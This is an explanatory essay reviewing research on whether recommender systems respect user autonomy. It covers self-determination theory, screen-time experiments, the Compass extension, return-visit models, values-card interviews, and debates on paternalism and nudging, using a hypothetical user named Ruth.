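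### The theory behind the questionnaires

The usual questionnaires draw on psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory, which holds that people need three things for motivation and well-being: autonomy, competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Perceived autonomy is a person's own report of acting by choice rather than under pressure.

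Calvo, Peters, Ryan and colleagues apply the theory to recommenders in *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* (2020). Citing Frankfurt, they describe autonomous actions as those a person endorses or would endorse. Autonomy in this sense differs from both independence and control. Someone who gladly lets a friend choose the film is acting autonomously, while someone who has to work through forty privacy settings before she can watch anything may not be. Pressure can also come from inside, as when people say "I can't help it" about their scrolling. If Ruth read history only to avoid feeling guilty, she would be less autonomous than if she read it because she valued it.

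Calvo and colleagues use a model with six "spheres" in which technology can support or frustrate autonomy. The table shows how the model applies to Ruth's request for more history.

| Sphere | What it covers | How Ruth might fare |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Why she started using the app | She joined because her running club insisted |
| Interface | Buttons and menus | She finds the topic menu easily |
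| Task | A single activity in the app | She sees the point of typing a request |
| Behaviour | The larger activity it serves | She wants to read history |
| Life | Her life as a whole | She still loses most evenings to the app |
| Society | Everyone, including non-users | Historians start writing shorter essays to suit feeds |

The platform would do well in a survey about the topic menu but not in one about Ruth's evenings. Calvo and colleagues cite an eight-week study of fitness trackers in which wearers' autonomous motivation fell. Focus groups suggested that the trackers had briefly motivated people through competition and guilt.

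Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, proposes judging how well a system respects autonomy by averaging its users' scores on the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a questionnaire that psychologists designed to describe individuals. Its three parts measure how well a person's actions fit her sense of herself, how much interest she takes in her own experience, and how far she resists outside control.

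Varshney's position paper reports no data. The index measures a fairly stable trait, so a month with a better feed might not change anyone's score. People who choose a calmer app may also have been more autonomous to begin with, so researchers would have to assign users to systems at random. Varshney also defines autonomy as having flexibility and control over processes and outcomes, which is close to the definition Calvo and colleagues reject. Adding useful sliders to a feed almost automatically makes people more autonomous by his definition, but by theirs it depends on whether people want the sliders and whether the feed serves what they value.

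### Feeling in control

Questionnaires for particular systems often mix several ideas. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), the questions on perceived control include "I could change direction at any time", and the questions on agency include whether users understood why the system had recommended something. A user could understand a recommendation but have no way to act on it, so a single average score could hide the difference between understanding and being able to act.

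Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a clickable mock-up of a TikTok-style app. It had sliders for how much the system should rely on information such as search history or friends' activity. Users could also add random posts or posts that challenged their usual views, and switch between modes for purposes such as focusing and relaxing. Before the session, participants gave the recommenders they normally used an average of 2.77 out of 5 for control. They gave the mock-up 4.51.

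The rise is large, but it is weak evidence of how a working feed would affect people. The study used a mock-up rather than a live recommender, so nobody could check over several weeks whether the sliders worked as described. It also had no control group, and participants were comparing their general impression of many apps with a new design that the researchers had just shown them. People can apparently feel more in control without any change in what they see. Some participants said that knowing the controls existed made them trust the system more, even if they never used them, and one said that having so many options made her think less about whether the company was selling her data.

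Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, tested working software. For three weeks, 46 Americans who wanted to change their YouTube habits watched videos through an app with three versions, using each for a week:

- The Explore version opened with an endless list of recommendations and played the next video automatically.
- The Focus version opened with a search box, hid recommendations unless the user turned them on, and had no autoplay.
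- The Switch version let people move between the two whenever they liked.

The researchers found that being able to switch to the recommendations gave people a greater sense of agency, more satisfaction and a closer match with their goals, although they had worried that people would switch whenever they felt tempted. Participants liked being able to start with a search and explore from there.

The experiment is limited as evidence about recommenders. Lukoff and colleagues deliberately made the Explore version distracting by adding the word "viral" to every search, so a design that did better than Explore might not do better than YouTube. The recommendations were also the most popular videos in each category rather than personalized suggestions. The study supports letting people choose between searching and browsing, but it did not test whether people benefit from control over what a recommender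 learns about them.

People can also feel less in control when a system helps them more. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes an experiment in which a high level of computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency, even when it helped them reach their goals. Ruth might feel less in control when a recommender finds her an excellent essay without being asked than when she picks a mediocre one from a menu.

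Restricting people's options reduced their perceived autonomy in an experiment from a very different setting. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants saw six possible actions, but for some groups an AI system had greyed out all but one, two or four of them. Participants with only one option felt less autonomous than the other groups, although they made the best decisions, because the researchers had ensured that their option was always the right one except in the last emergency, which nobody could solve. On a seven-point scale, the estimated gap in perceived autonomy between having one option and having six grew from 0.45 points after the first emergency to 0.88 after the ninth.

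Faas and colleagues report no difference in perceived autonomy between people with two, four and six options in a drone task. If the same were true of feeds, a platform could remove much of its users' choice before they felt any less free. The loss would also be harder to notice in a feed, because users don't see the posts that the system left out, while participants in the drone task could see the greyed-out buttons.

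### Acting on one's own plans

Many people have plans for how they use these services, often about which content they see. Before their experiment, Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users. About 40% said they were already trying to take more control of how they spent their time there, and another 8% planned to start within a month. Of the 817 goals respondents described, 37% were to spend less time on YouTube, but about half were to watch more of one kind of video or less of another. Educational or useful videos were the most common kind people wanted more of.

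The best evidence on whether people can carry out such plans comes from the screen-time experiment that Brown cites. In *Digital Addiction*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2022, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they used their phones. Some participants could set a daily time limit for each app. When they reached a limit, the app closed, and in most cases they could not override it immediately. Any change to a limit took effect the next day.

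Of the people with access to the limits, 78% set binding ones and kept them without being paid to. Over 12 weeks, people with access spent 22 minutes a day, or 16%, less on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers than the control group. They also reported a better match between their actual and ideal screen time, and on average were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks.

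These people gave up some control in the moment to follow their plans. Calvo and colleagues favor an account on which this can be fully autonomous, because a person can willingly accept a restriction. A survey that asked Ruth, just after the app closed, how much control she felt would probably miss this autonomy.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of people's use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. That figure depends on an economic model, and it is an average across people who differ widely. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the effect at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also note that short videos have become much more popular since the 2020 experiment.

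The surveys walked people through setting limits that matched the screen time they considered ideal, and the researchers think that offering the tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. This may help explain why people so rarely use the controls on most platforms. The experiment also shows that people stuck to a plan, but it doesn't show why they made it. Someone who set a limit because she valued her evenings would look the same in the data as someone who set one to stop her husband complaining. And the limits reduced how long people used an app without changing what it showed them, so Ruth could have cut her gossip from an hour to half an hour and still not have read any history.

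### Changing course

To change course, Ruth has to overcome her own habits, and the recommender has to respond. The same experiment offers evidence about habits. Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using the apps less for a while apparently made it easier to keep doing so, although the effect was fading.

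Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked at the recommender's side, by asking whether it had become harder for Amazon's book reviewers to change their tastes. He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, had introduced and demonstrated on MovieLens ratings. It starts with a score for each reader, category and period:

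Category score = sum of (book's relevance to the category × stars given)

A reader's normal range for each category runs from two standard deviations below her recent average to two above it. She counts as having changed her preference if her score rises above the range and later falls below it. The barrier is the sum of her scores between those two events.

Suppose Ruth reviews thrillers, and her normal range is 4 to 16. The range would normally move as she rates more books, but this example keeps it fixed. If her scores in four successive periods are 18, 12, 9 and 3, her barrier is 12 + 9 = 21. If her scores are 18, 9 and 3, her barrier is 9. A higher barrier is meant to indicate that she had to do more to show that her tastes had changed.

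Rystrøm applied this to reviews from 1998 to 2018. After adjusting for how many books people rated, he found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or roughly 43% over the period. This fits the theory he was testing, that companies profit from making their users more predictable and so have a reason to make tastes harder to change.

The study has a serious sampling problem. Only 50,626 of the roughly 15 million people in the data had rated more than 20 books and also changed their preferences in the way the measure requires. Rystrøm stresses that these very active reviewers don't represent Amazon's customers in general. The measure also leaves out the people who matter most to the question. A reader who wanted to give up thrillers but never managed to has no barrier score, and neither does one who gave them up so quickly that she had no scores in between.

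The reviews also show only indirectly what people buy and browse, which is probably what Amazon's recommender mainly learns from. The score rises whenever someone rates a book, even if she hated it, so five one-star thrillers count for as much as one five-star thriller. The data don't show whether readers wanted to change, and they include no comparison group that used Amazon without recommendations. Rystrøm accepts that he has not found a "smoking gun". The trend is a reason to look for better measures, but it does not show that Amazon's recommender made anyone's tastes harder to change.

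As one alternative, he suggests testing systems with automated accounts, like those used to test YouTube's buttons. This measures the system's response more directly than book reviews can, but it leaves out the user's own habits.

### Feeling autonomous in a narrowed feed

People can probably feel autonomous while their feeds narrow. Calvo and colleagues give the example of someone on YouTube who likes one slightly bigoted video and is shown more until almost everything he sees supports the same view. If he doesn't know that the system selected these videos for him, he is "likely to feel highly autonomous". They argue that his autonomy has still suffered, because he might not endorse what he is doing if he knew what the system had left out. Their working definition of autonomy therefore requires an absence of deception as well as a feeling of willingness. Questionnaires that rely on users'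 own reports can't detect deception that users are unaware of.

Calvo and colleagues argue this from a plausible case and did not measure how such users feel. The news experiment described earlier offers some indirect support, since readers who got mostly familiar articles thought their feeds were as varied as other readers thought theirs were. The experiment included no questions about autonomy, though.

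In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) identify several conditions for autonomy that users' own reports of feeling autonomous may miss. Their paper discusses philosophical accounts of autonomy, not questionnaires.

On internalist accounts of autonomy, a person is autonomous if she acts from motives she recognizes as her own. Externalist accounts also require her to respond to good reasons. Perceived autonomy is much closer to the internalist idea. Suppose Ruth finds a channel that blames the Thirty Years' War on a secret society, and she watches it eagerly without feeling pressured. She could score highly on a questionnaire about perceived autonomy even though the channel has damaged her ability to judge what she watches.

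A recommender may also change how users see themselves, and so how they answer questions about their preferences. Bonicalzi and colleagues describe how a system sorts people into categories and keeps showing them things that fit, until someone comes to think of herself as a fan of a genre that once meant little to her. If Ruth has come to see herself as a gossip lover, she may truthfully report that her viewing fits who she is. *Human Autonomy at Risk?* lists a related problem, adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want what is available to them. The paper also distinguishes authenticity (whether a person's desires are her own) from agency (whether she can act on them). A narrowed feed could make a user's desires less authentic without reducing her agency.

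Bonicalzi and colleagues also point out that autonomy depends on the opportunities people actually have. Ruth can't choose an essay that never reaches her feed, even if she chooses freely among the posts that do. A platform can also fail to respect a person without affecting her choices. If it tries to trick Ruth with a misleading headline and she sees through it, she stays autonomous, but the platform has still treated her as someone to exploit. Her answers to a questionnaire would probably show no harm in this case.

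None of this makes outside influence a threat in itself. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that nobody forms their tastes alone, and that a good recommender can help overwhelmed people find what they care about. They also accept that a system may sometimes describe people's tastes more accurately than they can themselves. Perceived autonomy is still worth measuring, because people who feel pressured usually have a reason to. But a low score is stronger evidence of a problem than a high score is of its absence.

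### Stated interests or endorsed values?

None of these studies compared a feed based on stated interests with one based on endorsed values to see which made users more autonomous. The SwitchTube experiment varied the interface, and the screen-time experiment varied whether people could bind themselves to a limit. Khambatta and colleagues compared two kinds of preference but did not measure autonomy as an outcome.

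A direct test could randomly assign people to one of two feeds for several months. One would be based on the topics they listed, and the other on what they wanted to care about, as stated after an interview. Both feeds would need the same controls, because any difference in results might otherwise come from those. Researchers could ask participants how free they felt and check whether they had done what they planned at the start. They could then have everyone drop one interest and measure how long the feed took to adjust.

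The results might well conflict. The stated feed could make Ruth feel more in control, because she would see a typed request take effect almost at once. The other feed might do more to help her finish a history book, as she had planned. A platform that measured only how much control people felt would then choose the feed that did less for her plans.

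## How could a system learn what its users endorse?

A feed built on endorsed values needs a way to learn what those values are and detect when they change. Clicks reveal little about these values, and few people would sit through a long interview every month. Researchers have proposed asking people as they scroll, tracking whether they come back, asking them again a few days later, or occasionally interviewing them in depth.

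### Asking while people scroll

*Compass* describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. A user types a preference and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model then lists the kinds of video the preference covers. If Ruth typed "history", the list might include battles and royal families but leave out ordinary people's letters.

The extension gives her chances to correct the list without leaving the feed:

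- If it can't tell whether a video fits a preference, it asks whether she wants more like it, and uses her answer to revise the list.
- If she dislikes a video after watching several of the same kind, it offers to create an "Avoid" preference.
- From time to time, it summarizes what she has been watching and how her preferences have changed the feed.

This works because YouTube loads upcoming videos in advance, which lets the extension examine them before Ruth reaches them. A model describes each video from its title, tags and other details, plus three still images. The software then measures how close the description is to each of her preferences and asks her about borderline cases.

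The extension also changes what YouTube recommends. When fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours fit a "See More" preference, the extension searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. In effect, it gives YouTube the clicks that Ruth wishes she had made. If the feed is slow to change, the extension inserts a suitable video directly. It also removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before she sees them.

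The researchers tested the extension on 15 people over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full version. The other seven wrote their preferences on a separate page and got no prompts. When they saved a "See More" preference, the software started the background viewing once, and they had to restart it themselves if the feed drifted. The software also filtered out videos that matched their "Avoid" preferences.

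| Average per person | Full version | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% | 0.009 |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% | 0.001 |
| Videos matching an "Avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% | 0.082 |
| Rating of own control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 | 0.032 |

The clearest difference was in the number of changes people made. Those with the full version made 92, 73 of them without leaving the feed, while the whole comparison group made one. One member of that group forgot the system existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". People with the full version rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but these differences were not significant.

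The other results are less certain. The groups differed from the start, since five of the seven people in the comparison group normally watched short videos for at least two hours a day and nobody in the other group did. A model judged which videos matched, and it scored 0.68 against participants' own labels on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The comparison group's feeds were also improving by about six percentage points a session while the other group's stayed level, so a longer study might have found a smaller gap.

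Participants wrote 154 preferences, mostly about topics such as "Champions League" and "Beatles history". Few concerned how varied or fast-paced a feed should be, or how to stop watching. The researchers think questions asked during a video draw attention to what is on screen. *Compass* therefore seems good at keeping a feed in line with what people ask for, but the study does not show that it can find out what kind of viewer they want to be. The entries "ragebait" and "brainrot" come closest to expressing that, if the people who listed them wanted help resisting videos they found hard to skip.

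### Watching who comes back

Four researchers at Meta have proposed a method that asks users nothing. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the idea that people keep returning to a platform that benefits them, while the pull of a merely moreish session soon fades. They adopt the division between an impulsive and a reflective side that Kleinberg and colleagues used to model a single session, and apply it to how often someone opens the app:

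λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

Here, λ(t) is the rate at which Ruth opens the app at time t, in visits per day. The base rate, μ, is how often she would open it if earlier visits had no influence. The sum runs over her earlier visits, and t′ is the time of each one. A visit prompts an average of α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through lasting value. These effects fade at the rates β₁ and β₂. In the model, impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

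The model represents Ruth with two sets of coordinates, one for what she finds moreish and one for what benefits her. The better the content she saw in a session fits the first set, the larger α₁ is, and likewise for the second set and α₂. The system estimates both sets from what she saw and when she came back, then ranks items using only the second.

Suppose β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. An evening of gossip has an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1, and an evening of history has the reverse. The table shows how many visits per day each evening adds to Ruth's rate.

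| Time since the session | After gossip | After history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

An evening of gossip and an evening of history each directly prompt half a later visit on average, so counting visits would not distinguish them, but the timing of the visits does. If gossip brings Ruth back, it does so within hours, while the effect of history lasts for days.

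Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data can separate the two influences under certain conditions. One condition is that what Ruth sees must not depend on when she visited before, but a real feed adapts after every visit. The researchers tested the method only on simulated users whose behavior followed their model. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many. Fewer might be enough, and the researchers suggest pooling data from similar users. But if most people with Ruth's viewing history are happy with gossip, pooling would hide the difference between them and her.

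Habit is a more basic problem. Suppose gossip leaves Ruth with a habit of checking for the next instalment, and the habit fades as slowly as the benefit of history, so both rates are 1. An evening of either would then add 0.18 visits per day after one day, and their effects would be equal at every other time too. In the simulations, estimates of what a user found moreish and what benefited her were very inaccurate when the rates were equal. If the habit faded more slowly than the benefit, the model would wrongly count the habit as value, because it treats the longer-lasting influence as value.

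This could easily happen, since the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that habits can take weeks to fade. The model goes wrong when a habit depends on the content, so habits that don't would do less damage to the ranking. If Ruth opened the app at ten every night regardless of what it had shown her, for example, her habit would mostly raise the base rate.

Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, and that people may keep returning even when a platform isn't meeting their goals. They cite evidence that benefit and long-term use tend to go together, and expect their method to be better than engagement at showing which way to adjust a feed. That is plausible on average, but Ruth could be an exception. The model would also undervalue an excellent essay that led her to close the app and go to the library.

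### Asking again later

A few days after Ruth watched something, a platform could ask her whether it had been worth watching. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described "rough research note", includes delayed ratings like this in a plan for recommenders that serve people's considered values. The system would also record what users are drawn to, which items lead them to others they value, and when they would rather have done the chores or taken a nap. Occasional interviews would prompt more reflective answers. The plan combines these sources to avoid relying too heavily on any one of them.

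Delayed ratings rely on people judging better once the immediate attraction has worn off. This seems likely for a divorce clip, but people also forget what they watched. By Friday, Ruth may remember so little of a video from Tuesday that she rates it by its title. She would then be judging history videos in general, much as the participants in the ideal-preference experiment may have rated finance articles by type. Forethought acknowledges that people may find it hard to judge afterwards which content was useful.

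The system would also have few ratings to learn from. If Ruth sees 100 items a day and rates five a week, she rates fewer than 1% of them, and a model has to predict her answers for the rest. Forethought says that a good system needs a lot of data about people's long-term preferences, but that collecting the data may require a good system. It suggests starting with people who want such a feed enough to put up with clunky questions. These people are probably unhappier with their habits than most, so a model trained on their answers might overestimate how much other people want to change.

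The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats the settings users choose as the most reliable evidence of what they want, but notes that only a fraction of users adopt them. Platforms could otherwise look at which accounts people follow, or survey a sample of users and perhaps train models to predict everyone else's answers. They could also ask small groups to deliberate at length about what the recommender should aim for. Any prediction of long-term value has to rest on wishes that users, or a representative sample of them, have explicitly expressed. This standard, which return visits alone would not meet, is reasonable because people may return out of habit.

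When a platform tries to learn what a user endorses, how carefully she considered an answer probably matters more than whether she gave it through a setting or a survey. Ruth ticked baking in her settings on a whim that lasted a weekend. If settings always outranked surveys, that tick would count for more than a thoughtful survey answer about history.

### Interviewing people about their values

For *What are human values*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a chatbot that interviews people about their values. It uses Edelman's idea that values are things people look for when they choose. The chatbot starts with a choice and asks what the person pays attention to when making it. If they reply with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. If they are stuck, it can ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire.

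The chatbot then checks that each thing on her list matters to her in itself, not only as a means to something else. Finally, a language model writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and the list. She can edit the card until she is satisfied.

The researchers tried this on 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and politics. Each participant considered how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question, such as one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended with a card, including some who began with slogans. The researchers' summary, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, reports that 89.1% felt well represented.

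Participants also read short stories, written by GPT-4, about characters who moved from one value to another, and said whether each character had become wiser. A recommender could ask its users a similar question to tell growth from drift. If Ruth's card changed after a year, the system could ask her what the new card corrected or the old one had missed. An answer such as "I used to care only about who won" would suggest growth. If she had no answer, her feed might have changed her tastes.

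Feeling well represented by a card is weaker evidence of endorsement than acting on it, and the study did not follow participants to see whether they acted on their cards. People may also accept a flattering card because a chatbot wrote it well. The researchers acknowledge that the model's own biases could affect the process, particularly through the stories.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the method to AI systems and institutions more generally. They argue that preference rankings and free text both mix values with things like impulses, social pressure and addiction, and that a fixed format for values gives a system grounds for leaving these out. They imagine assistants that store a person's values in a form she can inspect and dispute, and that ask what she means by them. If someone said she wanted to live healthily, the assistant would ask whether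 she cared about enjoying physical activity or about better test results.

They also warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell what a person would have said unprompted from what she accepted at the system's suggestion. They raise this as a problem with free text, but it also applies to the values interview, since a model conducts the interview and writes the card. They call approaches like theirs "still mostly theoretical" and ask whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI system in ways that users would endorse.

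The interviews concerned ChatGPT's answers, but Edelman had been thinking about feeds for years. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, he says that in his earlier work on social media he asked what a recommender would need to know about people to recommend things that are really good for them. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a 2023 post about an early version of the method, imagines being Instagram's recommender and wondering about this. The recommender would have a record of clicks and pauses and a string of numbers for each post, but nothing to show whether people regretted watching or what they were looking for in life.

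### Ruth's interview

Suppose Ruth's platform adopts the interview, and the chatbot asks what she looks for when she chooses something to read. She replies that she ought to read more serious things. This is a rule, so the chatbot asks what would be good about following it. She isn't sure. It then asks about a time when she read something the way she would like to, and she remembers the diary of a town clerk whose council had to decide whether to open the gates to an army. The diary held her attention because nobody in the council room knew how things would end.

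The chatbot drafts a card called "Deciding in the dark", with four things that Ruth looks for:

- moments when people had to choose without knowing what would happen
- the reasons they gave at the time
- consequences that nobody expected
- facts that are worth bringing up at dinner

When the chatbot asks whether each of these matters in itself, Ruth laughs and deletes the last one, which was about her brother-in-law.

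A language model then has to score posts against the card. The Meaning Alignment Institute suggests training such a scorer for a chatbot's answers by having people rate how well the answers express a value, or by having the model critique its own answers. Either method could work for posts. The score can enter the ranking formula the same way a typed request does. The table below compares the card with a simple request for history, using invented numbers and a weight of 1.

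| Post | Old score | Fit with "history" | Score with request | Fit with card | Score with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip about the actor's divorce | 1.49 | 0 | 1.49 | 0.1 | 1.59 |
| Ten-minute story of a siege | 1.10 | 1 | 2.10 | 0.9 | 2.00 |
| A couple explain how they decided to part | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.8 | 1.85 |
| Essay on the war, mostly troop numbers | 0.81 | 1 | 1.81 | 0.2 | 1.01 |

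The request and the card both put the siege first. The request puts the essay second, although it contains little Ruth cares about. The card puts the essay last and the couple's story second, even though that story has nothing to do with history. If the card is accurate, its ranking gives her a better feed than the one she asked for in the menu.

The platform would still have to guess how much weight to give the card against gossip that Ruth enjoys, and with a weight below about 0.49 the clip would stay in first place. It would also have to guess when the card applies, since she may want the siege video on a Sunday morning and the clip after a bad day at work. The scorer could also be wrong. Software given only a title, some tags and three still images, as in *Compass*, could recognize a video about a siege but might not be able to tell whether it explains the council's reasons.

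The card also leaves out the patience Ruth hopes to develop. A one-minute video about a hard decision would score as highly as a chapter on the same subject, so the platform would have to guess how quickly to move her on to longer pieces. A delayed rating might show whether the siege story was worth her time, but not whether she was ready for something twice as long. If she thought of the diary only because she had read it recently, another interview in the spring might produce a different card.

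### Who would pay for it?

Even a platform that knew what Ruth endorsed might have little reason to act on it. Platforms that rely on advertising earn more when people consume more. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection turns into engagement figures for the recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for investors. Anyone at the company who wanted to use Ruth's card would have to justify the effect on those numbers.

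The return-visit method suits an advertising business best, because the company already wants visits and users don't have to answer any questions. But habitual visits are just as profitable as visits that reflect lasting value, so the company has little incentive to check whether its model distinguishes between the two. Agarwal and colleagues caution that a platform could increase its daily active users by making sessions more engaging in the short term.

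Users could pay instead, but probably not much. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people offered an extra 35 cents a month for ideal recommendations. If a platform earned ten cents in advertising for each hour of use, that would cover a loss of seven minutes of use a day. At the same rate, a feed that Ruth used for half an hour less every evening would cost the platform $1.50 a month.

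Add-ons such as *Compass* can change a feed without the platform's consent. Forethought expects that platforms might actively resist them, because they draw attention away from the content that earns the most from advertising. YouTube could easily obstruct *Compass* by changing how its desktop page loads videos, which the extension depends on. It would have legitimate reasons to do so, because the extension's background tab creates views and likes for videos that nobody watched, which could mislead creators and advertisers. The researchers also point out that software able to delete videos from a feed could delete advertisements too. The extension relies on paid language models, so someone would have to cover that cost, and it doesn't yet work on phones, where people watch most short videos.

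A new platform would not need access to an existing platform's page, but it would start out knowing nothing about Ruth. *Compass* suggests that simulated viewing could train a new feed on the preferences someone had built up elsewhere. Forethought thinks the main advantage of such services is that people should prefer them on reflection. It also thinks established platforms would have to respond if they lost enough users. But people don't always use what they prefer on reflection, so Ruth could sincerely believe the new service was better and still open the old one at ten every night.

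Edelman and colleagues propose that an intermediary bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay platforms according to how much they improve those users' lives, as judged by the users' own values. Platforms would then have a reason to learn what people endorse, but also to manipulate the measure. If payment depended on delayed ratings, for example, a platform could ask Ruth about the evenings when she read history and skip the others. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the problems still to solve. As a partial safeguard, the Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that outsiders survey users about regret and loss of self-control, which would keep the platform from choosing which evenings to ask about.

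## When does serving a better self become paternalism or manipulation?

Even if Ruth's platform had no financial reason to mislead her and sincerely tried to follow her values card, it would still have to give what she said in one interview more authority than what she does at ten o'clock every night. The platform is being paternalistic if it steers her towards history because it judges that history is good for her, and it comes close to manipulating her if it does so by changing what she wants in ways she can't see. Economists who want to help people choose better face a similar problem when they decide which of a person's inconsistent choices express what she really wants.

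### The search for a rational self

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students who could choose either a coffee mug or money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. Selling rather than choosing is a poor reason to value a mug twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

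Preference purification would treat at least one of these figures as a mistake to correct. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They test this view by imagining SuperReasoner, who is like an ordinary man named Joe but has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is more prominent. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If so, he could also take whichever is more prominent without error. Correcting Joe's mistakes may therefore reveal no hidden preference, because he may not have one.

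The criticism also applies to models that give a user's reflective side the final say, such as Kleinberg and colleagues'. Infante and colleagues point out that slow, reflective thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and may mainly support it, so we can't assume that the reflective side has consistent preferences of its own.

Interviewing people about their values doesn't avoid the problem either. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden argues that people's views about what matters in life depend on the moment as much as their choices do. He cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people overrate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. An interviewer who asks Ruth to remember her best evening of reading will make reading seem central to her life. If the interviewer had asked about her friends instead, her card might have described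 the pleasure of swapping gossip, and a designer who admires history books might have dismissed it as a first draft.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. A platform can likewise discount an accidental tap without a theory of Ruth's true self. Beck argues that purification doesn't need an inner rational agent if it relies on structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes. But Ruth could make her attitudes coherent in several ways, including by giving up on history. Infante and colleagues suggest more modestly that economists could simplify inconsistent data for practical use without claiming to have found what people really prefer. Under that approach, the platform would treat Ruth's card as a working summary of one conversation.

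### Opportunity instead of preference

Sugden would judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. Someone choosing a pension at 30 doesn't need to know whether at 70 she will want to take a world cruise or leave her money to stray dogs, because a larger pension is better for her either way. Sugden also rejects the idea that people are autonomous only when they endorse their own desires. For him, autonomy is a person's sense of being in control of her actions, so Ruth can be autonomous while watching gossip on a whim.

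A platform that followed Sugden would offer Ruth several rankings, a good search box and an easy way to leave, and would not try to work out which self was the real one. This would protect her from other people's ideas about how she should spend her evenings. However, a feed has to put something first, and that affects what she picks. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make the same point about a cafeteria, whose director can't simply give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because their choices depend on the arrangement of the food.

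Some people may also want fewer options. Sugden concedes that he has said relatively little about people who recognize their own self-control problems, such as townspeople who wish they could stay away from a new hypermarket because they fear how it will affect their tastes. *Taking psychology seriously*, a critique based on self-determination theory, calls his approach a step in the right direction but insufficient.

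### The defence of nudging

Thaler and Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism. They favour nudges, which steer people but leave them free to choose otherwise, and say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) compares a nudge to a GPS device. The driver chooses the destination, and the paternalism concerns only the route.

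Ruth resembles Ted, one of Sunstein's examples, who smokes but wishes he had never started. Graphic warnings on the packet lead him to quit, and he welcomes that help both before and after it works. To find out how common such cases are, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, and 70% said yes. Sugden (2017) objected in a reply, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, that the question set a very low bar and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge.

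Sugden thought a better test would be how many people use tools to restrain themselves. He cited a betting firm with 2.7 million online users, about 3,000 of whom (roughly 0.1%) locked their accounts each week with its "panic button". The screen-time experiment described earlier is closer to Ruth's case. With some guidance, most of the people who could limit their own phone use did so. For social media at least, Sunstein seems to be right that many people want help with self-control.

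Personalization strengthens Sunstein's case, because a recommender can put different things first for each person, while a cafeteria has one counter for everyone. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) argues that because people care about different things, AI systems that help them choose should be highly personalized and leave them a great deal of freedom. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) adds that such systems could respect people's autonomy and dignity while helping them overcome poor information and bias. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that even these systems steer people towards choices they would not have made on their own.

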